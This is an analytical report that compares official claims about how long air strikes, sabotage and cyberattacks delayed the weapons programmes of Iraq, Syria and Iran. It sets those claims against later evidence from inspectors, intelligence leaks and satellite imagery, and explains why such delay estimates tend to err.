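Four months later, American and British forces bombed Iraq for four nights to weaken its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes and its missiles. DVIDS's *Four Nights; 100 Targets* (1998), a US military news report, quotes Defense Secretary William Cohen as saying the strikes had degraded Saddam Hussein's ability to deliver chemical and biological weapons. General Hugh Shelton, the most senior US officer, said they had degraded the weapons programme itself.

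The damage to buildings was fairly well established. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that the strikes severely damaged or destroyed 43 targets, moderately damaged 30, lightly damaged 12 and left 13 untouched. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the operation, called it "74 percent successful". Counting moderate damage or worse as success gives almost the same figure, 73 of 98 targets.

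On 8 January 1999, Zinni said that his command had "upped" its estimate of how long Iraq would need to repair the damage "from one to two years" (Kozaryn, 1999, *Zinni Says Saddam's "Shaken, Desperate"*). He may have meant that the estimate had doubled or that it was now between one and two years. Later official statements used the second reading, but presented it as a set-back to Iraq's ballistic missile programme rather than a repair time.

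American intelligence analysts thought rebuilding the damaged missile plants could take one to two years, but that Iraq could return the programme to its earlier level within one year by using other facilities. They also thought Iraq had almost certainly moved whatever critical equipment it could to safety. Zinni, by contrast, said the buildings had not been empty and the strikes had hit one-of-a-kind equipment that Iraq could get only from abroad. If he was right, recovery would have had to wait for replacements, and spare buildings would have helped Iraq much less.

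Nobody could check on the ground, because UN inspectors had left just before the bombing and Iraq did not let them back until late 2002. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group could search sites and question the people who had worked there. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991. The report found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. Iraq had also abandoned its existing biological weapons programme by the mid-1990s.

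Shelton's claim therefore described damage to work that had already stopped. Analysts can correctly estimate that a bombed former weapons laboratory would take a year to rebuild, even if the strike didn't delay any weapon. The Survey Group did conclude that Saddam wanted to resume some of this work once UN sanctions ended. Destroying useful equipment might have delayed that restart if sanctions had ended in 1999. But they lasted until the invasion, which gave Iraq more than four years for repairs.

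The missile programme was real, so Cohen's narrower claim about delivery is easier to defend. The U.S. Air Force's *1998*, a short official history, likewise describes serious damage to missile development but says that the effects on any programme for weapons of mass destruction "were not clear". By 2002 Iraq was producing a missile that exceeded the UN's 150 km range limit. That fits a delay of one to two years, but also a much shorter one, because nobody knows when Iraq would have built the missile without the strikes.

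### Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, 2007

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's Deir ez-Zor province, on 6 September 2007. The following April, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said that the target was a covert reactor capable of producing plutonium and had been "damaged beyond repair". An American intelligence official quoted by Mother Jones said that Syria had probably started building the reactor in 2001, had completed it in the summer of 2007 and was close to operating it. Israeli intelligence had expected it to be operational by December 2007, according to BICOM, a British research centre that studies Israel. Israel did not admit the raid until 2018.

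Syria denied that the building at al-Kibar was a reactor, levelled the site and never fully answered the IAEA's questions. In 2011 the agency could say only that it was "very likely" a reactor. The evidence improved after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that samples from three related locations contained processed uranium. In August 2026 inspectors returned to al-Kibar, where excavators had uncovered cooling infrastructure that the IAEA called "consistent with" that of a reactor (Zappei, 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*). IAEA chief Grossi said the reactor had been "almost completed" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*).

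Israel and the United States had therefore judged the building correctly, and Syria never repaired it. But much of the rest of the programme had survived. In July 2026 Syria's new government told the IAEA about an undeclared store, where inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. About 55 tonnes were fuel rods, and the rest was scrap and waste. Grossi said his team had to "tear down walls" to reach the material (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). The inspectors also visited a store holding large quantities of graphite, which slows the neutrons in this type of reactor (Axios, 2026, *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time*).

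Outsiders had known very little about Syria's production of reactor fuel. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*, written after the 2008 briefing, said that Syria's work on making fuel had never got beyond laboratory scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted that the IAEA had been unable to establish where the reactor's fuel was when Syria's civil war began. Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* that the agency has now confirmed that Syria had a plant that made the fuel.

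The surviving fuel may have made little difference to the delay. If Syria had immediately started another reactor and built it as slowly as the first, it would have finished in late 2013, just under six years after the date Israel expected. Syria could have made new fuel during construction, so the existing stock would have saved time only if making fuel took longer than building the reactor. The stock would have mattered much more if Syria had a second, hidden reactor near completion. Analysts who did not know about the fuel would have expected that reactor to start much later than it could have.

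Syria's actual delay cannot be measured, because it did not rebuild. Civil war began in 2011 and the government later lost most of the province, which might have ended the project even without the raid. A working reactor would also have been only one step towards a bomb. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* points out that no public evidence shows that the reactor ever operated, and that the IAEA does not claim that Syria ran a plant for separating plutonium. Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that inspectors linked one related site to "planned reprocessing activities", so Syria apparently meant to separate plutonium, although Grossi said that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged".

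### Stuxnet, 2009–10

Stuxnet was a computer worm that attacked the centrifuge control systems at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War* dates the worm's release to June 2009 and repeats a January 2011 New York Times claim that Stuxnet had significantly disrupted, and so delayed, Iran's nuclear work.

Stuxnet's target was certainly an enrichment plant. Estimates of the damage depend on how many centrifuges stopped working, and *A Fierce Domain Stuxnet* puts the loss at nearly 1,000 out of 9,000. Even if that figure is right, the direct loss of output was small. If all 9,000 had been running equally well and Iran took a year to replace the broken ones, it would have lost a ninth of a year's output, or about six weeks. If it replaced them after six months, it would have lost about three weeks. A much longer delay would require some further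 effect, such as engineers postponing new cascades while they looked for the fault.

Ivanka Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) is the most direct challenge to the claim that Stuxnet caused a large delay. She calls the evidence of the worm's impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and concludes that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. Production rose in the year after the worm's supposed discovery, according to a press account of her paper quoted in Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities*.

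Rising production is good evidence that the worm did not cripple the plant, but it does not rule out a delay. Iran was expanding its enrichment programme, so output might have risen faster without the worm. If output rose by half in a year when it would otherwise have doubled, the worm would have delayed the programme even though production grew. Defenders of the original claim need evidence of how quickly Iran would otherwise have expanded, such as its plans for installing machines, and Barzashka needs similar evidence to show that the delay was close to zero.

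She goes further and suggests that Stuxnet may have benefited Iran overall, because the worm exposed weaknesses that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, and because Iran increased its potential to make a bomb while other countries thought its programme had been set back. The second reason is plausible even if the worm did cause some delay, since an exaggerated estimate of the set-back can make governments less worried than they should be. But a net benefit is hard to establish without knowing what Iran learned from the attack and whether it would have found the same faults anyway.

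Researchers still disagree about how much damage Stuxnet did. Aanonsen (2025), in *Stuxnet, revisited (again)*, calls the damage "major", while *A Fierce Domain Stuxnet* says that the worm did not cripple Iran's enrichment and that its effect on when Iran could build a bomb is unclear. The loss of 1,000 machines is compatible with a delay of a few weeks to a few months. Claiming a delay of years would require much better evidence than anyone has published.

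### The explosion at Natanz, April 2021

On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power to the underground centrifuges at Natanz. *Blackout Hits Iran Nuclear Site in What Appears to Be Israeli Sabotage* (Fassihi, Gladstone and Bergman, 2021) cited unnamed Israeli and American intelligence officials who said that Israel was responsible and that Iran could need at least nine months to restore the plant's production. Iranian officials called the attack nuclear terrorism but denied that it had severely reduced production capacity, according to Janes, a defence intelligence publisher.

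In *Iran's Newest Nuclear Steps Won't Make Up for Delays Caused by Explosion* (2021), JINSA, a Washington think tank that favours a tough policy on Iran, expected Iran's latest expansion to reduce breakout time to one month. It estimated that the explosion had added back almost two months by taking 5,060 of Iran's oldest type of centrifuge offline. JINSA did not have a count of broken machines. It seems to have assumed that every centrifuge of that type stopped, because 5,060 is exactly the limit set by the 2015 agreement.

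The nine-month and two-month figures can both be right, because the officials were estimating how long it would take to restore output, while JINSA was estimating the increase in breakout time. A reader who took "nine months" as the delay to a bomb would have had a figure more than four times JINSA's estimate.

Iran's response made even the shorter figure a poor guide. Two days after the explosion, it announced it would enrich uranium to 60%, a level it had not reached before. Its foreign minister said it would replace the old centrifuges with more powerful ones. By March 2022, eleven months after the sabotage, US officials put Iran's breakout time at as little as one week. By JINSA's figures, it had been nearly three months just after the explosion.

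Iran achieved this by using better machines and building up a stock of more highly enriched uranium, so it did not need to restore the old plant exactly as it had been. The officials' nine-month estimate could have been an accurate forecast of repairs, but it was little help in predicting the state of the nuclear programme nine months later.

It remains disputed whether the sabotage delayed Iran at all. Without it, Iran might have reached a breakout time of one week sooner. Or it might have waited longer before enriching to 60%, in which case the attack brought the date forward. Iran had been expanding its programme before the explosion, so it could well have enriched to 60% anyway.

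### Syria's chemical sites, 2018

On 14 April 2018, after a suspected chemical attack on the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired just over a hundred missiles at three Syrian sites. They hit a research centre at Barzah, in Damascus, and two storage sites near Homs. General Kenneth McKenzie of the Pentagon's Joint Staff told reporters that the strikes had hit the heart of Syria's chemical weapons programme and would set it back for years. He acknowledged that some of the programme remained and that Syria might still be able to carry out a chemical attack.

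Satellite images left little doubt that the missiles had flattened the Barzah buildings, but it was less clear what had been going on inside them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, had inspected Barzah in November 2017 and reported no sign of prohibited activity. Syria might have hidden any weapons work from the inspectors or done it elsewhere.

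Since Assad's fall, inspectors have learned that Syria's chemical weapons programme was much larger than the country had admitted. Syria had declared 26 sites, but Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) reports that more than 100 others may have been involved. If only a tenth of those were involved, the programme had about 36 sites, and the 2018 strikes hit at most three of them.

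The new government has given inspectors far better access, taking them to production and storage sites they had never seen, according to The Star's *Chemical weapons inspectors granted access to Assad-era sites in Syria, say sources* (2025). They have since collected thousands of documents, and one of six samples they took contained traces of a nerve agent, according to Noon Post's *Damascus Reopens the Chemical File* (2026). In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found hidden aerial bombs, rockets and production materials, as Army Times reported. If Syria already had these in 2018, the strikes left it with weapons and materials, as well as technical knowledge, from which to recover.

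These discoveries weaken the idea that three targets made up most of the programme, but they do not disprove McKenzie's estimate. Many of the sites may have closed before 2018, and Barzah might have done work that no other site could do. Later damage may also prevent inspectors from telling when work at a site stopped. Some of the places they visited in 2025 had been looted or bombed, and Israel attacked known chemical weapons stocks after Assad fell, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

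McKenzie's estimate of "years" is also hard to test without knowing which activity he meant. OPCW investigators later concluded that the attack on Douma had used chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical. Losing a research centre might delay work on a new nerve agent for years but hardly affect chlorine attacks. No published evidence establishes the length of the delay, though documents the OPCW now holds may show what Barzah was doing in early 2018 and whether another laboratory took over.

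### Comparing the claims

The table separates each claim into the judgements behind it.

| Operation | Main claim | Target | Damage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Shifa, 1998 | The factory made an ingredient of VX | Probably wrong, but disputed | Right | None claimed; zero if the plant made only medicines |
| Desert Fox, 1998 | Missile work lost one to two years; other weapons programmes degraded | Right about missiles; the other programmes had stopped | Right about buildings; loss of equipment disputed | Plausible for missiles, but perhaps under a year; none to the stopped programmes |
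| Al-Kibar, 2007 | A nearly finished reactor was beyond repair | Right | Right about the reactor; fuel and graphite survived elsewhere | No figure claimed; Syria never rebuilt |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Iran's nuclear work was significantly delayed | Right | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges; disputed | Disputed; probably weeks or months |
| Natanz, 2021 | Restoring output would take at least nine months | Right | Disputed | Possibly right about repairs; a poor guide to breakout time |
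| Syrian chemical sites, 2018 | The programme was set back for years | Barzah's role unclear; many other sites possible | Right about buildings | Unknown |

Only Desert Fox and the 2021 sabotage led to claims that gave the delay as a number of months or years, and both numbers began as estimates of repair time. Repair time is the easiest kind of delay to estimate from photographs or reports of damage. It equals the delay to a weapon only if the programme is still active, needs that site and has no quicker way to work around the loss.

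The strongest evidence about Iraq and Syria came after their governments fell. The Iraq Survey Group reported nearly six years after Desert Fox, and inspectors found al-Kibar's fuel almost nineteen years after the raid. Iran's government is still in power and controls most of the evidence about Stuxnet and the 2021 explosion, which helps explain why those two disputes have lasted so long.

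## What does the record on Iran since June 2025 show?

Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. By 2 July, American, Israeli and UN officials had given at least six estimates of how long Iran would need to recover. Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed that June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (13 November 2026). Most of what outsiders have learned since the raids therefore comes from satellite images and leaks.

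### The estimates and their clocks

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) issued its report the day after the American raids, and CNN had the contents a day later. *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran’s nuclear* (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025) reported that the agency's analysts thought the underground plant at Fordow had survived and Iran's centrifuges were largely intact. They also thought Iran had moved at least some of its highly enriched uranium before the raids. The analysts formally rated their conclusions "low-confidence", according to Al-Monitor's *Pentagon*.

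The table lists the DIA's estimate and those that followed. The last two rows come from The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters story that relied on three unnamed sources.

| Date | Who | Estimate | Clock | Evidence given | Stated confidence | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | DIA | "Maybe a few months" | Unclear; progress towards a weapon, according to Al-Monitor | Early view of damage, centrifuges and uranium | Low | Leak |
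| Late June 2025 | CIA director | "Years" | Overcoming the damage to nuclear facilities | Loss of the only known uranium-metal plant | None reported | Closed briefing, then press reports |
| Late June 2025 | Director of national intelligence | "Years" | Rebuilding Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan | Not described | None reported | Public statement |
| 25 June 2025 | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" | Ability to build nuclear weapons | Combined effect of both countries' strikes | None reported | Public statement |
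| 29 June 2025 | Head of the IAEA | "A matter of months" | Running a few cascades | Iran's surviving industrial and technical capacity | None reported | Television interview |
| 2 July 2025 | Pentagon | One to two years, "probably closer to two" | Unclear | Unspecified assessments inside the department | None reported | Press briefing |
| Summer 2025 | US intelligence agencies | Nine months to a year, up from three to six months | Building a bomb | Not described | None reported | Leak, May 2026 |
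| Spring 2026 | US intelligence agencies | No change | Building a bomb | Not described | None reported | Leak, May 2026 |

The public American and Israeli estimates were all for a year or more, while the leaked figures imply a delay of less than a year. Some of this difference arises because the estimates measured delays to different things. But the Israeli statement of "many years" and the later American estimate of "nine months to a year" were both about the ability to build weapons, so they can't both be right.

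The DIA had about one day to prepare its report, too little for a thorough assessment. Under American doctrine, assessing a whole target system takes days or weeks. Intelligence officials had warned before the raid that the bombs might not destroy Fordow's underground halls. With so little new evidence, the analysts may have relied heavily on what they already expected.

The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, told lawmakers that Iran would probably need years to overcome the damage, citing in particular the loss of its only known plant for making uranium metal. (Al-Monitor places this plant at Natanz, but the IAEA lists it at Isfahan.) ECFR thinks Iran could build another reasonably quickly, or make the metal in laboratories elsewhere. American intelligence seems to have reached a similar view, because it thought Iran might have a bomb within a year, and Iran would need to make the metal by then.

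### An added three to nine months

The figures Reuters obtained give the time to a bomb both before and after the raids, so they allow a rough calculation of the set-back:

smallest set-back = 9 − 6 = 3 months

largest set-back = 12 − 3 = 9 months

The analysts' true range may be narrower. Suppose they were unsure whether making the weapon itself would take three months or six, and thought the raids had not affected that stage. The same uncertainty would then be in both estimates and would cancel out when one is subtracted from the other, since 9 − 3 and 12 − 6 both equal 6. The wider range is right only if the uncertainty after the raids had a different source, such as how quickly Iran could now set up a hidden plant.

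A set-back of three to nine months is close to the DIA's "maybe a few months". This is weak support for the DIA's estimate, since its analysts probably worked from much of the same evidence as the rest of the American intelligence community. However, the agencies did not move towards "years" once they had more time.

Rebuilding Iran's enrichment plants could take years even if the delay to a bomb is short, because Iran would need very little of its old enrichment capacity to make one. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) counts 125 full-sized cascades at the three declared enrichment plants before the war. Iran was installing about six a month in 2025. At that rate it would need 21 months to replace them all, even if it already had the machines and somewhere to put them. But a single cascade of its better centrifuges could turn 60% enriched uranium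 into enough material for a bomb in about 25 days.

Suppose, using invented timings, that Iran took five months to prepare a small hidden hall with one cascade and bring in some of its 60% enriched uranium. It then took one month to enrich enough for a bomb and four months to make the weapon. Iran would have a bomb after ten months, with more than 99% of its cascades still missing.

The American estimate makes most sense as the time Iran would need to build a bomb once its leaders gave the order, so it stays the same until they do. In May 2026 analysts still put Iran nine months to a year from a bomb. If they had been predicting a date in the summer of 2025, they should by then have thought Iran was close to a bomb or already had one. American agencies and the IAEA say that Iran stopped work on a warhead in 2003, although Israel and some experts think it secretly continued important parts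 of that effort.

### The uranium nobody has checked

The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, 184.1 kg up to 20%, 6,024.4 kg up to 5% and 2,391.1 kg up to 2%, all in the form of the gas that centrifuges use. Its inspectors calculated these amounts from Iran's declarations, their own checks up to 12 June and the past output of the plants. The agency reckons about 42 kg of the 60% material per bomb, so the 440.9 kg would be enough for ten.

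The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* cites the agency's November 2026 report, which lists 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. The second figure is exactly the sum of the three lower enrichment categories from June 2025. The numbers have not changed because inspectors have had no way to update them.

Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where the uranium is. The IAEA believes about half of the uranium enriched to 60% was in the tunnels at Isfahan. Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports a more detailed estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that studies satellite images of nuclear sites. The institute puts 265 to 287 kg at Isfahan, up to 80 kg at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. If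 that estimate is right, losing everything at Isfahan would still leave Iran with 154 to 176 kg, enough for three or four bombs if it could dig the material out.

The tunnels at Isfahan are probably open. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso) compared satellite images up to November 2025 and found that Iran had cleared the northern entrance, which appeared open on 20 November, and had built two thick barriers that would stop a cruise missile from flying straight in. In February 2026 the IAEA confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 60% in the tunnels, and said it had seen regular vehicle traffic near the entrance (Cyprus Mail, *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections points at Isfahan*, 2026).

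The condition of the tunnels is less clear. Albright and his co-authors think the damage inside could be severe if the American missiles carried a newer type of warhead, but the Pentagon did not answer their question about the warhead. Diplomats told The Jerusalem Post in February 2026 that the complex seemed largely unharmed. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe Iranians can still reach the uranium through a narrow access point, which fits the diplomats' account better.

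If so, rubble is no longer the main obstacle. According to ECFR, American agencies say they are highly confident they could detect and respond to any attempt to remove the stock. Iran may therefore be leaving it alone for fear of another strike. That delay would end if its leaders decided to take the risk or found a way to avoid detection. The cylinders are roughly the size of scuba tanks, so moving them wouldn't require large vehicles.

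Losing the 60% stock would delay Iran much longer. By Iran Watch's figures, a secret plant with 1,044 advanced centrifuges would take about 14 months longer to make material for five weapons if it had to start from uranium enriched to 5% rather than 60%. Reuters took the unchanged American timeline to suggest that a much longer delay might require destroying the stock or removing it from Iran.

The early argument about whether Iran had moved its uranium had less bearing on the delay than it seemed to at the time. The DIA thought Iran had moved some of it, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he had seen no intelligence that it had. In November 2025 the IAEA still believed the stock had not left the three sites, and the following June its head, Rafael Grossi, called this the "widespread impression" (The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from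 peaceful activity*). Hegseth may well have been right about the location, but uranium left in a deep tunnel probably survived the raids, so his point doesn't support the claim that they obliterated the programme.

### What the strikes broke

The next table goes through the production steps, using the damage reported by ECFR and the IAEA. The last column covers only the quickest route, which starts from the 60% uranium.

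| Step | Damage | What Iran may still have | Needed for a first bomb by the quickest route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrating ore | Only plant, at Ardakan, likely destroyed | Older stocks of concentrate | No |
| Making gas for centrifuges | Only plant, at Isfahan, destroyed | About 9,000 kg of enriched gas | No |
| Making centrifuges | Strikes hit workshops at Karaj, Tehran and Isfahan | Machines made before the war | Only if too few machines work |
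| Enriching uranium | Natanz and Fordow destroyed or badly damaged | Idle machines; an uninspected plant at Isfahan | Yes, for a weapons-grade bomb, but one cascade would do |
| Making metal | Main plant, at Isfahan, destroyed | Laboratories elsewhere | Yes |
| Testing explosives | Strikes probably pierced a test chamber | Experience from earlier tests | Possibly |
| Scientific expertise | Israel killed an estimated 11 to 20 scientists | Colleagues they trained | Yes |

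The loss of the ore and gas plants is the least doubtful damage, and it could cause a long delay if Iran ever had to replace its enriched uranium. Albright and colleagues note that the gas plant relied heavily on imported equipment that sanctions now cover.

The evidence about the centrifuges is less certain. Albright and colleagues laid a photograph of Natanz under construction over one taken after the American raid and found that the bombs had left a hole directly above an underground hall full of centrifuges. The site's main and backup power supplies were still in ruins in November 2025, and Iran had scattered at least 19 cooling units around the grounds, presumably to protect them from another attack. The hall cannot enrich uranium without power and cooling. At Fordow, soil still blocked the tunnel entrances, and Iran had filled in the holes above the ventilation shafts after what looked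 like a damage inspection.

These images are strong evidence of functional damage. They also cast doubt on the DIA's early view that the centrifuges were largely intact, at least for machines that were spinning when the bombs fell. But they can't show how many survived. ECFR notes that nearly 4,000 of Iran's centrifuges were not running at the time, which made them less vulnerable to the blast. If one in twenty of those still works, Iran has enough for a cascade.

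Iran may also have had centrifuges at a fourth enrichment plant. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA that it intended to set one up at Isfahan. The agency arranged to inspect the site the next day, but cancelled because Israel had begun its attack. Seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Albright and colleagues think Iran meant to build it inside the Isfahan tunnels, close to much of the 60% enriched uranium. If Iran had already installed even a few cascades there and they survived, it could produce weapons-grade uranium sooner than estimates based only on Natanz and Fordow would suggest.

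An attack in the autumn of 2024 destroyed Taleghan 2, a building at Iran's Parchin military complex that analysts link to weapons research. By November 2025, about a year later, Iran had almost finished replacing it, with a large cylindrical chamber inside that might be suitable for testing explosives. This is one example of how fast Iran can rebuild, although a single building is much easier to replace than an enrichment plant. Israel later struck the site again, and ECFR thinks the strike probably pierced the chamber.

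### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. President Donald Trump said one of his main reasons was to prevent Iran from building a nuclear bomb, but after two months of war, the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build one had not changed since the previous summer.

One reason is that the United States mostly attacked non-nuclear targets, including Iran's leaders, conventional forces and arms industry. Israel hit several nuclear facilities, among them a uranium-processing plant in late March. Some analysts also told Reuters that few major nuclear targets remained that an attacker could destroy easily and safely. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear programme, said that Iran still had all its nuclear material as far as anyone knew, probably in places too deep for American bombs to reach.

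The war could still have caused a short delay even though the estimate did not change. The estimate is a range three months wide, and analysts might not revise it for a few extra weeks. It may also leave out other effects of the war. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that destroying Iran's air defences had reduced the nuclear threat because Iran could no longer protect its sites during a rush to a bomb. If he is right, the war made a bomb less likely without changing how long Iran would need to build one undisturbed.

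David Albright objected for a different reason, arguing that killing scientists had destroyed practical know-how and made it considerably less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. This could lengthen the delay beyond the official estimate, particularly if Iran wanted a reliable weapon. But outsiders have little evidence of what the dead scientists knew that their colleagues do not. Reuters' sources described a broad consensus among the agencies, with occasional outliers.

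The war may also have affected Iran's intentions. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggested in September that Iran's case for building a weapon might be growing. If the war leads Iran's leaders to order a bomb they would otherwise not have built, it will have brought an Iranian bomb closer, even if building one after the order takes as long as it did before.

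### Missiles: a quicker test

Claims about Iran's missiles are easier to check because Iran keeps firing them. In April 2026 the White House said the war had destroyed more than 85% of Iran's defence industry and had "razed" its ballistic missile arsenal and production capacity. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran's remaining missiles were running out. In November American officials told The Wall Street Journal that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles (Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*). They called this a low-confidence assessment, according to The Times of Israel's *US intelligence believes Iran could still have up to 2,500 missiles*. Israeli officials put the number above 1,500, and a Western official said Iran had at least 1,700 and was making up to 50 more a month.

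These figures don't fit easily with the estimates from before the war. The Jewish Chronicle's *Iran ‘building 50 missiles a month’ in push to replenish arsenal* reports that Israel thought Iran had about 2,500 ballistic missiles when the war began, and that Iran had since fired at least 2,200. If it had made 50 a month for the eight and a half months to mid-November, it would have added about 425:

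2,500 + 425 − 2,200 = 725 missiles

That is less than half the lowest current estimate, even if the strikes destroyed none. Iran may have started with far more missiles than Israel thought, made more during the war, or now have fewer than officials believe. The totals may also cover different types of missile. Whichever explanation is right, subtracting one published estimate from another does not show how many missiles the strikes destroyed.

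The claim that the arsenal had been razed was probably wrong. For it to be true, all the later estimates would have to be far too high, which is unlikely given Iran's continuing attacks. The claim about industry could still be roughly true. American officials say Iran is making missiles more slowly than before the war, largely from stored components, and a state can keep doing that after losing most of its factories. Iraq similarly kept its chemical shells in 1991 after losing the plants that filled them.

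Iran recovered quickly from the first war. Simone Ledeen, a former Pentagon official, said it had completely rebuilt its missile arsenal in about eight months, between June 2025 and February 2026. By November, Israel was again worried about how fast Iran was restoring its missile factories, according to CBS News' *Trump says next move on Iran may not come until 2027*. Enrichment would not necessarily recover as fast, because Iran urgently needed missiles and has evidently chosen to rebuild them, whereas it has shown no sign of trying to restore Natanz or Fordow.

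### Which nuclear estimates have faced a test?

On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no activity since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of the damaged nuclear facilities. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* also reports that Tulsi Gabbard, the former director of national intelligence, told Congress in writing earlier in the year that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it.

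The three plants are still out of action after seventeen months, so a forecast that Iran would restore them within a year would have failed. But if Iran has not tried to restore them, the seventeen months don't show how long the work would take, and so don't support her estimate that it would take years.

The Pentagon's estimate of one to two years is also hard to check. If it referred to restoring enrichment at the bombed sites, the first year has passed with no visible sign of this and the second ends in the summer of 2027. Grossi's "matter of months" is just as hard to check, because he was describing what Iran could do. A few cascades in a small building might also escape notice, and in February 2026 the IAEA could not say whether Iran had stopped all enrichment.

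Satellite images can also miss repairs at known sites. The Jerusalem Post published a photograph from January 2026 of a new roof over a destroyed building at Natanz. Grossi evidently did not count this as reconstruction, and Iran may only have wanted to conceal the ruins while it searched them, but the roof also hides any later work underneath from satellites.

Iran also would not have to rebuild in the same places. It has spent several years digging a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain, just south of Natanz, which neither Israel nor the United States visibly attacked in June 2025. Iran has said the complex is for assembling centrifuges, and Albright and colleagues estimate that it is also large enough for an enrichment plant. In November 2025 the tunnels appeared nearly finished but not yet in use. Grossi's list of repairs to damaged facilities would not include work there.

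The American estimate of nine months to a year remains untested, since there is no public evidence that Iran has started to build a bomb. Nothing has disproved Israel's estimate of "many years" either, though American intelligence contradicts it. In November 2026 Hegseth said that "more than 80 per cent of Iran's nuclear industrial base is gone", but he didn't explain in that remark what the total included. The DIA's wartime success rate for Iraq in 1991 was misleading because it left out the sites that nobody knew about, and the plant at Isfahan could cause the same error for Iran.

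Inspectors could settle some of this fairly quickly by weighing the uranium and counting the surviving centrifuges. Iran let them visit its power plant at Bushehr twice in the three months before the IAEA's November report, but it ruled out a return to regular monitoring under present circumstances. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The United States has offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work.

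Further US strikes could make the 2025 estimates harder to test. Trump said in November that he would decide on more strikes after the start of 2027, and Gulf News' *Will US strike Iran again?* lists Pickaxe Mountain among the possible targets. If the United States bombs it, any delay in Iran getting a nuclear weapon will reflect at least three rounds of attacks, and outsiders will find it much harder to tell how much of the delay the first round caused.

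## Why do the estimates err, and in which direction?

After a strike, analysts assess the damage at the sites on the target list. If the list leaves out much of the programme, they can assess every listed site correctly and still badly overstate the damage to the programme as a whole. This happened in 1991 because Iraq had nuclear sites that had not been discovered.

### Counting only the known targets

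Suppose a strike destroys 90% of the capacity that analysts know about, but they know about only 40% of the whole. The share of the whole programme that the strike destroys is then

0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, or 36%

Destroying every known plant would raise the figure only to 40%. If analysts knew of 60% of the capacity, the same 90% success rate would raise it to 54%.

The error gets much larger when analysts convert capacity into time. Suppose that before the strike all the plants together could make the material for a bomb in one year, and that the state neither repairs nor adds any afterwards. With 64% of its capacity left, it needs almost 19 months, a set-back of about seven. Analysts who know only the listed plants count 40% of the original capacity before the strike and 4% after it. They calculate that the work would have taken two and a half years and will now take 25, so they report a set-back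 of more than 22 years.

The simple percentage can also understate the effect. Hidden plants may depend on parts or materials from a known one, so losing the known plant could stop them too. But a government that expects an attack has good reason to hide the sites it most needs, so the hidden sites may matter more than an equal number of known ones.

Target lists can also include the wrong places, as they did for Iraq's chemical weapons in 1991. Destroying one of these places counts as damage to the programme, even though it does the programme no harm.

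### From wreckage to delay

A destroyed building is weak evidence about what was inside it. In 2003 American commanders believed that a missile strike had killed Ali Hassan al-Majid, the Iraqi official known as "Chemical Ali", but their forces captured him alive months later. Brian O'Neill, who teaches intelligence at Georgia Tech, cites this case in Just Security's *What Counts as a Win?* and argues that modern sensors can make people more prone to such mistakes, because they assume a clear image gives a clear answer. After strikes on ISIS in Syria, coalition analysts often relied on overhead images and concluded that few civilians had died. Local sources reported many more deaths, and later reviews confirmed some of them.

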